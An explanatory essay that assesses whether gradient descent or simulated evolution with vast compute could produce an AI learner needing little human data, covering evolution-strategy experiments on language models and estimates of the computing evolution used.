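# Whether Crude Search and Large Compute Will Produce Advanced AI, and How Much Data That Would Take

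## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Engineers now build most AI systems by choosing a kind of program with many adjustable numbers, writing down a way to score it, and letting an automatic process adjust the numbers until the score is good, rather than by writing the program line by line. The process makes a huge number of small changes and continues in whichever direction improves the score, without any insight into the problem. Biological evolution works in much the same way, though far more slowly, and it produced the human brain. A person can learn a new card game in an evening, even though evolution needs many generations to change anything.

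A line of argument in AI forecasting starts from that contrast. If a crude process once produced a learner much better than itself, a crude process running on computers might do it again, and the resulting machine could learn how the world works from its own experience. It would need little of the books, web pages and human ratings on which developers train AI today. A shortage of human text, which is a serious problem for systems that learn by reading it, would therefore do little to slow the development of such a machine.

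### The argument in five steps

1. Evolution, a crude search, produced the human brain.
2. A crude search on computers, by gradient descent or by simulated evolution, could with enough computing power produce a learner comparable to the brain.
3. That learner may learn much faster than the search that made it, as people learn much faster than evolution does.
4. It would build its own picture of how the world behaves, from what it observes and what it tries.
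5. It would therefore need little data made by people or about people.

Only step 1 is a claim about history. Step 2 depends on what "enough" means, since an amount of computing that is possible in principle can still be out of reach for centuries. Step 3 requires the search to find something that learns, but a set of good reflexes might have scored just as well. Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone, because a machine could need very little data and still need most of it to come from people.

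### Search, and what comes out of it

In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes machine learning as a search over programs. Someone who wants a strong noughts-and-crosses player but doesn't know the right strategy can list every possible strategy, play them all against each other and keep the winner. For harder tasks the list is astronomically long, so the usual method is local search, which starts with a random candidate, tries small tweaks until one does better, and repeats from there. This is crude search in its simplest form, and it requires no understanding of why a tweak helped.

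In modern AI the candidates are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of weighted sums. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large network has hundreds of billions of them or more. Random tweaking gets too expensive at that size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the guessing with calculus. For each parameter w it computes how the error L, measured on a small random sample of the data, would change if w rose slightly. Then it moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error:

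new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. For example, suppose the model y = a·x + b starts with a = 2 and b = 0, and has a single data point where x is 3 and y should be 9. The model's answer is 6, so its squared error is 9. The derivatives of the error are −18 for a and −6 for b. With η at 0.01, a becomes 2.18 and b becomes 0.06, so the answer rises to 6.6 and the error falls to 5.76. Training a large network repeats this step many times with billions of parameters. Cotra likens it to trying every direction at once instead of sampling a few. SGD is still crude, because the derivative gives only the downhill direction from the current point and no information about what lies past the next rise.

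As an algorithm, evolution is a loop of copying, random variation and selection. It has no derivative to guide it, only feedback on whether the whole organism survives. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern compares this to running a business whose owner learns only whether it has gone bankrupt, which gives one bit of feedback on millions or billions of decisions. Averaged over enough businesses, good decisions accumulate among the survivors, but the method is very slow. Simulated evolution runs the same loop on a computer, with programs in place of organisms and a score in place of survival.

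Evolution and AI training both have two layers, and most of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing them up. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates the difference with a Pac-Man player in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). The program that chooses moves based on the screen is the inner algorithm, and the training procedure that repeatedly edits that program is the outer one. Evolution is also an outer algorithm, which edits the brain through the genome. Once the editing stops, the inner algorithm runs on its own, so a person can work on a hard question without further natural selection.

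The Pac-Man player may not learn anything more once its parameters are fixed. An inner learner is the special case in which the search produces something that can itself learn from new experience. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) drew a related but narrower distinction. It called the outer search the base optimizer and coined "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that internally searches for options that score well on its own objective. The paper's biological example shows why step 3 is not automatic. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. Humans also pursue goals by means that were absent from their evolutionary past, such as building computers. The paper described the conditions under which a search produces mesa-optimizers rather than heuristics as very poorly understood,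 and offered evolution as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Byrnes rejects the analogy as a forecast for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of a human mind) because he expects people to write its learning algorithm themselves.

### Three quantities of data

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A chess program that plays at master strength after a thousand games is more sample-efficient than one that needs ten million, even if it computes for longer over each game. When an outer search produces an inner learner, "it needs little data" can refer to any of three quantities. The first is all the data the outer search consumes, including data used on candidates it discards. The second is the data the finished inner learner consumes from when it starts running until it is skilled. The third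 is the part of either that is human-specific, meaning data that people made or that is about people.

The human case shows how far apart the first two can be. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, put the number of neurons alive on Earth at any one time at about 10²⁵, counting insects and all other animals, and nervous systems appeared less than a billion years ago. That makes at most about 10³⁴ neuron-years of animal experience for natural selection to work on. One human brain has fewer than 10¹¹ neurons, so twenty years of growing up comes to about 2 × 10¹² neuron-years. The ratio is around 5 × 10²¹. It is surely too high as a measure of what went into human intelligence, since most of those animals were nobody's ancestors and most selection was for other things. But cut it by a factor of a billion and five trillion is left. (What it would cost to repeat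 the search on computers is a separate and much-disputed question.)

A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours and in that time has learned to walk, talk, read and perhaps drive, with far less text than a language model takes in. This person's ancestors passed down a genome, which is a recipe for building a learner, but no records of what they had experienced.

Part of the explanation is that people have a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen, including the results of their own actions. Someone with a good world model can reject a bad plan without trying it. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that brains plan for outcomes decades away and for events that happen less than once in a lifetime. People couldn't learn to do this by trial and error within one life, because the necessary trials don't occur in that time.

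The comparison fits step 5 less well when it comes to human-specific data. There were no people for nearly all of evolution, so the search that produced the brain used almost no human-specific data. But children learn by listening to people, copying them and being corrected by them, and they inherit a culture full of ideas that, as Byrnes notes, early humans did not have. Children do learn a good deal without help, such as that dropped cups fall and that walls are solid, but nobody becomes an engineer that way. So although humans are good evidence that a vast search can produce a learner with modest lifetime data needs, they give little reason to think that the learner can do without data from people.

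### How developers build the strongest systems of late 2026

The leading models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the first and larger stage, SGD adjusts a network to predict text, piece by piece, over an enormous collection of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 lists the training data as public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Much of this is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulation or a set of programming tasks, and the procedure makes actions that led to reward more likely. Paid workers also compare answers and pick the better ones. Anthropic released the next version, Claude Fable 5.2, in November, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos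 5.2*, found no meaningful difference in the company's account of its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model of that name to years of work on the same two stages and on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended.

This recipe partly follows the argument. The outer search is SGD with very large amounts of compute, as in step 2, and the model it produces can learn a little. Given a few worked examples or the manual for an unfamiliar tool, the model will often pick up the task with its parameters unchanged, which researchers call in-context learning. The resemblance to evolution stops about there. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that developers train one network, which keeps what it learns in training, rather than running an outer search over learners that each start from nothing, go through billions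 of learning steps and disappear after the search has taken a single step.

Current language models reverse step 5. People wrote most of the text these models learn from, and the models that generate synthetic text were themselves trained on human text. Reinforcement learning (RL) reduces this dependence somewhat, since a computer can check whether a program runs without human help, but it starts from a model already trained on a large part of the internet. The success of these systems is therefore strong evidence of what crude search can do with enough computing power, but little evidence of what a learner could do without human text.

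### Where the argument comes from

The argument's earliest recognisable forerunner is in the paper where Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. Turing estimated that about sixty programmers working for fifty years might write the necessary program by hand, and he wanted a quicker method. He suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and then educating it. Nobody would get the child machine right the first time, so an experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing explicitly compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to the hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. The process should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of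 a weakness can think of a change that would fix it.

Turing's proposal anticipated the combination of an outer search and an inner learner by more than seventy years, although an intelligent person would do part of the searching. It is not a precedent for step 5. Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Rewards and punishments would not be enough, since the information they convey to the pupil cannot exceed the number given. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit a great many times. Turing therefore also wanted the teacher to be able to tell the machine things in language.

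Later, the roboticist Hans Moravec in the 1970s and the philosopher David Chalmers in 2010 argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably produce it too, and before very long. Shulman and Bostrom distinguished two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success suggests that the problem is not too hard, whatever method the engineers use. In the second, the engineers rerun evolution itself on computers fast enough to match the work of natural selection. Step 2 resembles the second version but allows SGD as a substitute for evolution.

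Shulman and Bostrom also found a problem with both arguments. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets with life, the intelligent beings on that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as we do. Step 1 is therefore weaker evidence for step 2 than it looks. How much weaker depends on unsettled questions about how to reason when one's own existence is part of the evidence. They concluded that the objection can be wholly or moderately defused, depending on the answers, and that the evolutionary record should still raise confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

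The best-known modern argument of this kind is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (Sutton, 2019). Sutton sees one pattern repeating over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, but progress stalls and a more general method using far more computing does better. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The pattern repeated in Go twenty years later, with programs that learned by playing themselves, and it also appeared in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton expects search and learning to keep improving as computing grows, and advises building in only those two methods and letting them find the rest: "We want AI agents that can discover like we can".

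Sutton's essay supports only part of the argument, though people often cite it in support of the whole. Sutton argues against programmers writing human knowledge into a system by hand. A developer could follow that advice fully and still train a system on any amount of data that people produced. The speech recognisers that Sutton counts as successes learned from huge training sets.

In the same year, the computer scientist Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) went further and proposed leaving nearly everything to search, including the network's architecture, its learning algorithm, and even the environments in which it learns. Clune calls this the only approach "we are certain can work", because it has already worked on Earth. The selection effect weakens this evidence somewhat, since one success shows that evolution can produce intelligence but not how often it does. Clune also acknowledges that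 natural evolution used unfathomable amounts of computation, and says it is an open scientific question how to get the same result with the computing that people will actually have.

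## What gradient descent and evolution can find for a given amount of compute

Natural selection acted on a vast number of organisms. A computer search will test far fewer candidates, so its success depends on how much it gains from each one. Gradient descent and evolution are both crude in the sense of step 2, but in theory evolution can need more steps than gradient descent by a factor as large as the number of parameters in the network.

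### One step of gradient descent

Every SGD step needs the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the error, one per parameter. Developers compute it with backpropagation, which gets all the slopes from a single pass backwards through the network. They could also estimate each slope by nudging one parameter, running the network again and seeing how much the error changed, but with a billion parameters that would take a billion extra runs for one small step.

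Backpropagation saves computation by reusing intermediate results. For example, a network with only two weights, a and b, might compute h = a·x and then y = b·h. If x is 2, a is 3, b is 1 and the right answer is 10, running forwards gives h = 6 and y = 6, so the squared error is 16. Going backwards, the slope of the error with respect to y is −8. Since y = b·h, the slope for b is −8 × 6 = −48, and the slope for h is −8 × 1 = −8. Since h = a·x, the slope for a is −8 × 2 = −16. This last step reuses the slope for h, so it doesn't have to go through the second layer again. The same method works for a network with a hundred layers. Each weight needs roughly one multiplication on the way forwards and two on the way back, so a training step takes about three times as much computation as running the network.

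Yurii Nesterov's *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011) states that if a program computes a function by a sequence of differentiable operations, computing the full gradient takes at most four times as much compute as computing the function itself. However, the computer has to store every intermediate result in memory. Researchers have known about this limit on compute since the early 1980s, and by Nesterov's account it almost ended practical interest in methods that don't use gradients.

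### One step of an evolution strategy

Researchers who apply simulated evolution to large networks mostly use a family of methods called evolution strategies (ES). An evolution strategy starts from one parent network and makes N candidates from it by adding a small random number to every parameter. If θ is the parent's whole list of parameters, candidate i has the parameters θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve and σ sets how large the changes are. The computer runs each candidate and records its score Rᵢ. The version in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) then updates the parent by

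θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where α is the step size and Zᵢ is the candidate's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In words, the method averages the random changes, counting the ones that scored well positively and the ones that scored badly negatively. It needs no calculus, and it uses nothing about a candidate except its score.

The trouble is that the update is noisy. A network with n parameters can move in n independent directions, and at any moment only one of them, the gradient, is the steepest way up. The update moves the parent by about α in that direction, however large n is. In each of the other n − 1 directions, the random numbers mostly cancel but still move the parent by about α/√N, where N is the number of candidates. These movements are at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras they add up to a sideways movement of about α√(n/N).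 With a million parameters and a hundred candidates, the network moves 100 units sideways for every unit uphill. The search needs about as many candidates as parameters to bring the sideways movement down to the size of the uphill movement.

Nesterov, who later published the analysis with Vladimir Spokoiny, proved a matching bound on the number of steps. For smooth convex functions, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, random search without gradients needs at most n times as many steps as gradient descent, where n is the number of parameters. For functions with kinks, the bound for the simplest version of random search rises to the order of n². These are only upper bounds, and the loss functions of neural networks aren't convex. Even if the first bound held for a network with seven billion parameters, it would only show that random search needs at most seven billion times as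 many steps, which is compatible with almost any result. Only experiments can settle how well evolution does in practice.

### How much information a trial gives

We can also compare the methods by counting bits, where one bit is enough information to halve the number of possibilities. Picking the best of N candidates gives at most log₂ N bits, which is 4.9 bits for the best of 30 and about 20 for the best of a million. A population more than 30,000 times larger therefore yields only about four times the information. Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the same arithmetic to animals in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection cuts the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is 3 bits for that generation.

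Sexual reproduction loosens this limit by letting one descendant inherit useful mutations that arose in two different animals. Without it, those mutations compete, and one family line has to die out for the other to take over. In the physicist David MacKay's model, a population with mutation alone gains up to about one bit per generation, while a population that recombines genomes of G bits can gain on the order of √G, or 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million bits. When parents differ in many places, the number of good variants differs by about √G from child to child, so keeping the better half of the children raises the average by roughly that much. This is consistent with the log₂ N limit because a population makes many selections in each generation, and recombination keeps more of their results. However, MacKay assumed that every gene adds its own fixed amount to fitness. Real genes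 interact, and a mixture of two good genomes can be worse than either, so the true gain may be much smaller.

A trial that ends only in pass or fail gives at most one bit. If the candidate passes with probability p, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is one half, about 0.08 bits when p is 1%, and about 0.01 bits when p is 0.1%, so a search that nearly always fails gains almost no information from each further failure.

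Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a language model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning (RL). In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token (a word or piece of a word). Specifying one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, but once the model can guess most of what comes next, about 3 bits per token are left to learn. In RL, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a pass or fail result, and perhaps a million for long programming tasks. At a million tokens, RL provides something like a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of compute.

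Yet RL plainly works, and often quickly. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that it can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, far too few for pretraining to do the same. Millidge speculates that this is because RL's few bits are all about success at the task, while most of pretraining's bits concern things like the exact wording of a sentence. Training a model to predict its own successful answers token by token provides some evidence for this. It gives far more bits than a pass or fail, from much the same text, but in practice it works less well than RL. Ord had anticipated part of the objection. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he notes that the wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

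So the number of bits a training method receives is a poor guide to how useful the method is, but it does limit how much a model can learn from scratch. Millidge agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining must first raise the pass rate to a reasonable level, and doubts that RL could teach a model language from scratch. Ord suspects that the shortage of bits makes models very strong at what they practised, with smaller gains elsewhere. This matters for step 2, because evolution's only feedback was survival and reproduction. A machine search with equally sparse feedback would need an enormous number of trials. A search that also learned by prediction would have much denser feedback, and prediction works on video or sensor readings as well as on text.

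### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies use only scores, and their noise grows with the number of parameters, so they should do badly on large language models. Before 2025, researchers had mostly used them on networks with at most a few million parameters, often with thousands of candidates per step. Qiu and colleagues applied one to all the parameters of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 30 candidates per step.

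Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared ES with two standard RL methods, PPO and GRPO, giving every method the same number of attempts at training questions. They tuned the RL settings separately for each model but used one fixed setting for ES throughout.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Best RL result | ES |
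|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In most cases ES reached the RL methods' level with less than a fifth of the attempts. The result for the smallest Qwen model is informative because RL can only reinforce right answers that a model already produces sometimes, and this model almost never produced one. ES changes the parameters directly, so some of its candidates may behave in ways that the parent model never would.

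Countdown, though, is only one narrow puzzle. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give shorter answers, they found that ES changed its other behaviour less than GRPO did. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) disputes the reassuring interpretation of this result, arguing that the original experiments relied mostly on one dataset and never properly measured what the model loses during training. Gains on a single task are weaker evidence if the model gets worse at skills that nobody tested.

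Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used very large populations instead. Ordinary ES is slow on graphics chips because every candidate needs its own full set of altered weights. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each random change to a table of weights by multiplying one column of random numbers by one row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million, and all the candidates can share most of the arithmetic. This made training billion-parameter models with large populations about a hundred times faster, with little loss of accuracy. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance at this width, under a simplified model of the score. Their refinement of the method did better than the original in eleven of fourteen tests on models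 of up to 14 billion parameters, and was not significantly worse in the other three.

EGGROLL also improved a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters. After 12 hours of training on 32 graphics chips, the model's accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 questions. On a harder contest, its accuracy rose only from 11% to 13%.

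Sarkar and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that bears most directly on step 2, training a language model from scratch by evolution alone. The model had only six layers and predicted text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 candidates per step, it reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size. It also used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. With a population of two, the results were much worse. So evolution can pretrain a small model, and extra compute can apparently extract more from the same data. But the two networks had different designs, and the one trained by backpropagation used plain SGD, whereas developers normally train that type of network with Adam, a better variant. The result therefore doesn't show that evolution learns more from the same data than good gradient training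 does. Nobody knows whether the factor of 180 would stay the same, shrink or grow sharply in a model a million times larger.

### Why thirty candidates can be enough

By the noise formula, a population of 30 on a model with seven billion parameters should be hopeless, since √(7,000,000,000/30) is about 15,000. For each unit of progress, the model moves 15,000 units in irrelevant directions. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, confirm this figure and explain why it does so little harm. In their model, the expected gain from a step is the benefit of moving uphill minus a penalty of

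(α²/2N) · tr(Q)

where tr(Q) adds up how sharply the score curves downwards in all the directions together. Sideways movement is costly on a narrow ridge and free on a flat plain. If a pretrained model is flat in nearly every direction, tr(Q) is small for its size, and a modest N makes the penalty negligible. More candidates then bring almost no further gain. When Dailey and colleagues varied the population while training a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement per step levelled off at about 30.

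This also explains how the experiments fit with Nesterov's bound. The factor of n is for the worst case, in which the score may curve equally sharply in every direction. If it curves in only a few hundred of the billions of directions, the rest hardly matter. There was already evidence that pretrained models are like this. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters can work as well as adjusting all of them. In an extreme case cited in *Neural Thickets* (2026), a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to just 13 parameters.

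Dailey and colleagues also found that for most of the training, all 30 candidates scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. The random changes were large enough to damage every candidate, but the ones that pointed uphill did less damage. Averaging the changes cancelled much of the sideways movement and left an update about eleven times shorter than the random changes. Following only the best of the 30 changes, scaled down to the same length, also made progress, but less. Natural selection can't make progress this way, because a species declines if every offspring is worse than its parents. The success of ES on language models is therefore weaker evidence about blind selection than the word "evolution" suggests.

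The scores in the Sudoku run may have carried enough information to redirect abilities the pretrained model already had, but far too little to create them. The run had 500 steps of 30 candidates, each scored on 800 puzzles. If each puzzle counts only as right or wrong, a score takes one of 801 values and carries at most 9.6 bits. The whole run then supplied at most about 145,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, to a model with seven billion parameters.

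Other 2026 results are mostly consistent with this. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of different population sizes on school mathematics problems. A model with 0.5 billion parameters got worse late in training with 8 or 16 candidates and needed at least 32 to avoid this, while models with 1.5 and 3 billion did about as well with 16 as with 64. The larger models therefore needed smaller populations, the opposite of what the noise formula alone predicts. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with only two candidates once they stopped dividing the scores by their standard deviation. With two candidates, that division turns any difference, however small or accidental, into +1 and −1. They don't claim that two candidates are enough in general.

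*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that the sideways drift makes training unstable, and it searches only a small space built from directions already known to reduce the error. That may well be better engineering, but it brings gradients back in. Small populations can also work without pretraining. Dailey and colleagues used 16 candidates to train a 60,000-parameter network from scratch to recognise handwritten digits, though that is an easy task. For language, Cho and Han needed only two candidates on pretrained models, while EGGROLL used a million for a model trained from scratch. This suggests that most of the reduction in population size comes from earlier training by gradient descent.

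### Where there is no slope to follow

Evolution is still useful because many things worth searching over have no gradient. The small language model that Sarkar and colleagues evolved stores its weights as 8-bit integers and relies on arithmetic that clips numbers that are too big. A weight in such a network can't rise by a hundredth, so ordinary backpropagation doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to a system that joins a neural network to a conventional database or calculator, or to computer programs, where a line of code is either there or not. Clune's proposal to search over architectures and learning algorithms needs at least some gradient-free search. RL can handle some of these cases because it can use a reward that has no gradient, but it still needs gradients through the network that chooses the actions.

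Where stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies, it is very hard to beat on compute. It calculates the exact gradient on its sample of data, using about as much compute as three runs of the model. Evolution strategies (ES) use their runs to make a noisy estimate of much the same gradient. Sarkar and colleagues proved that when the random changes are small enough, the average ES update converges on the gradient. People who call SGD inefficient usually mean that it needs a lot of data, and a language model does read far more text than any person.

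Step 2, however, may require a search over whole learners, each of which can be scored only after a long period of learning. Backpropagation can in principle run back through that whole period, but the computer would have to store every intermediate result, and gradients over such long chains tend to shrink toward zero or grow very large. An evolutionary search needs only the final score. SGD's advantage is therefore likely to be smallest when the search most resembles the one that produced the brain, and a developer repeating that search might need an amount of compute closer to what evolution used.

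## How much computing it would take to repeat evolution

The usual estimate of the computing that evolution used is 10⁴¹ FLOP, a figure known as the evolution anchor. It comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Cotra was trying to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### Where the figure comes from

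Cotra multiplied the time for which animals have had neurons by the computing that all their nervous systems do each second. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so Cotra took the nematode, a small worm with a few hundred neurons, as the average ancestor. About 10²¹ nematodes are alive at once, and Cotra assumed that each one does 10,000 FLOP per second:

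10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Including larger brains adds little to the total. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, which is close to the worms' 10²⁵, but billions of people have existed for only a tiny part of the 600 million years.

The evolution anchor was a rough upper limit, and Cotra gave it only 10% of the weight in the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the forecast, lists five other estimates, from 10²⁴ FLOP (what one brain does while growing up) to 10³⁶ (training a brain-sized network on tasks that take years to score). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, while the evolution anchor alone didn't reach 50% until about 2090. The figure of 10⁴¹ was the middle of a wide range, so Cotra considered a higher requirement quite possible.

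Shulman and Bostrom gave an even wider range in 2012. They estimated how fast a computer would have to be to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year, which works out to between 10³⁸ and 10⁵¹ FLOP in total. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

### The world around the neurons

Cotra counted only the computation done by neurons. Nuño Sempere objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so a simulation has to compute the animal's surroundings as well. Sempere didn't know how large the error was. Simulating a world like the game Minecraft takes only about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, but simulating a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere might be far beyond any supercomputer.

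The size of this correction depends on how many separate environments the simulation has to compute. Using another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second to simulate the world would raise Cotra's total by less than half. That would provide about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second for every 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface, which is more than Minecraft needs, but only 4,000 for each worm. Giving every worm its own Minecraft world would raise the total to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. This would be very wasteful, since an animal with a few hundred neurons can't take in that much detail. The correction could therefore be almost nothing or more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the low end seems more plausible if the world is designed to need little computing.

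*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further. It argues that neurons have no special status in evolution, because natural selection acts on DNA through the whole organism and its environment, so a true upper limit would have to include every molecule. The essay assumes 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people and a factor of a million for other life and the environment, which makes 10⁴⁴ atoms. At one calculation per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. (The essay gives 10⁷⁰, but its factors multiply to 10⁶⁰.) Even this is far too low for simulating real chemistry, since molecular simulations normally advance about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds at a time.

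But a developer probably doesn't need to simulate the chemistry, since the networks in the previous section evolved without any molecules. The 10⁶⁰ figure is for copying the Earth, a much more ambitious project than repeating the search.

Another approach is to estimate a ceiling on how much computing evolution can have done from the sunlight reaching the Earth, since every computation uses energy. The forecaster Ege Erdil converted energy into computing at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit, and got a ceiling of roughly 10⁴⁵ FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft report by Ahuja and Schmidt, instead uses the efficiency of real biology. Its ceiling is 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of the whole body, both slightly below Cotra's estimate.

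These ceilings are less certain than they appear. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If all of it powered brains that each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, they would do nearly 10⁴⁷ FLOP in 10¹⁶ seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt's much lower figures therefore seem to depend on counting only a small part of the energy, and counting a different part could move the ceiling by several orders of magnitude. Their result makes 10⁴¹ FLOP look reasonable for the neurons, but it doesn't help estimate how much computing a simulated world would take.

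### What to search over, and what to skip

All these estimates assume that the developer already knows what to search over. Evolution searched over genomes, and the way a genome builds a body had been evolving for about three billion years before the first neuron. The 10⁴¹ figure excludes that earlier evolution. A developer would have to specify a set of possible designs that contains a general learner and that a search can move through in small changes without getting stuck. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. If the set contains no general learner, extra compute won't help, and if developers have to try many sets, they will have to search each one.

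Other corrections reduce the computing required. Natural selection acted mostly on traits other than intelligence, such as digestion and resistance to parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Population size depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, which needn't be a good size for a search. A developer could select directly for learning ability and stop running bad candidates early. Cotra allowed for better methods to cut the requirement to as little as 0.001% of its 2020 level, which would reduce 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶.

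*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 critique, puts the nematodes' share of the total at over 90%. It argues that the computing done by individual nematodes obviously has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that the whole estimate is therefore meaningless. This is partly right, because our ancestors at any moment belonged to one species, while 10²¹ is the population of an entire phylum. But someone rerunning evolution wouldn't know in advance which species of worm would have promising descendants, and might have to run a great many of them to get one success. How many depends on how lucky our own lineage was.

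### The selection effect

The estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP covers a single attempt that succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom's point that intelligent beings always find themselves where evolution succeeded therefore affects how much computing a repeat would take, as well as whether it is feasible. Suppose that animals with neurons produce human-level intelligence on only one planet in a million in the time they had on Earth. The inhabitants of that planet would count 10⁴¹ FLOP and could not tell from the count how rare their success was. A developer repeating the process would on average have to simulate a million planets, which would take 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

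Whether our existence is evidence against such bad odds depends on an unsettled question in probability. Imagine a universe with 10²² suitable planets and two hypotheses: intelligence evolves on one planet in ten, or on one in a billion. Under both, intelligent beings almost certainly exist somewhere, and all of them find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Our situation is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so it favours neither. Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were picked from all the observers who might have existed. This favours the hypothesis with more observers, here by a factor of a hundred million, and the objection largely disappears. However, the self-indication assumption would also let someone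 become almost certain that the universe is enormous without observing it, which many people find hard to accept.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that would count under either rule, and found some in convergent evolution, where separate lineages arrive at the same ability. The selection effect can explain any luck our own ancestors needed, but it doesn't explain success in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system that lived more than 500 million years ago. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems independently, and they can solve mazes and use tools. Crows and elephants are also good at solving problems, and their lineages split from ours long before there were apes. If getting from a worm to a flexible, learning brain took one-in-a-million luck, we wouldn't expect it to have happened several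 times on one planet.

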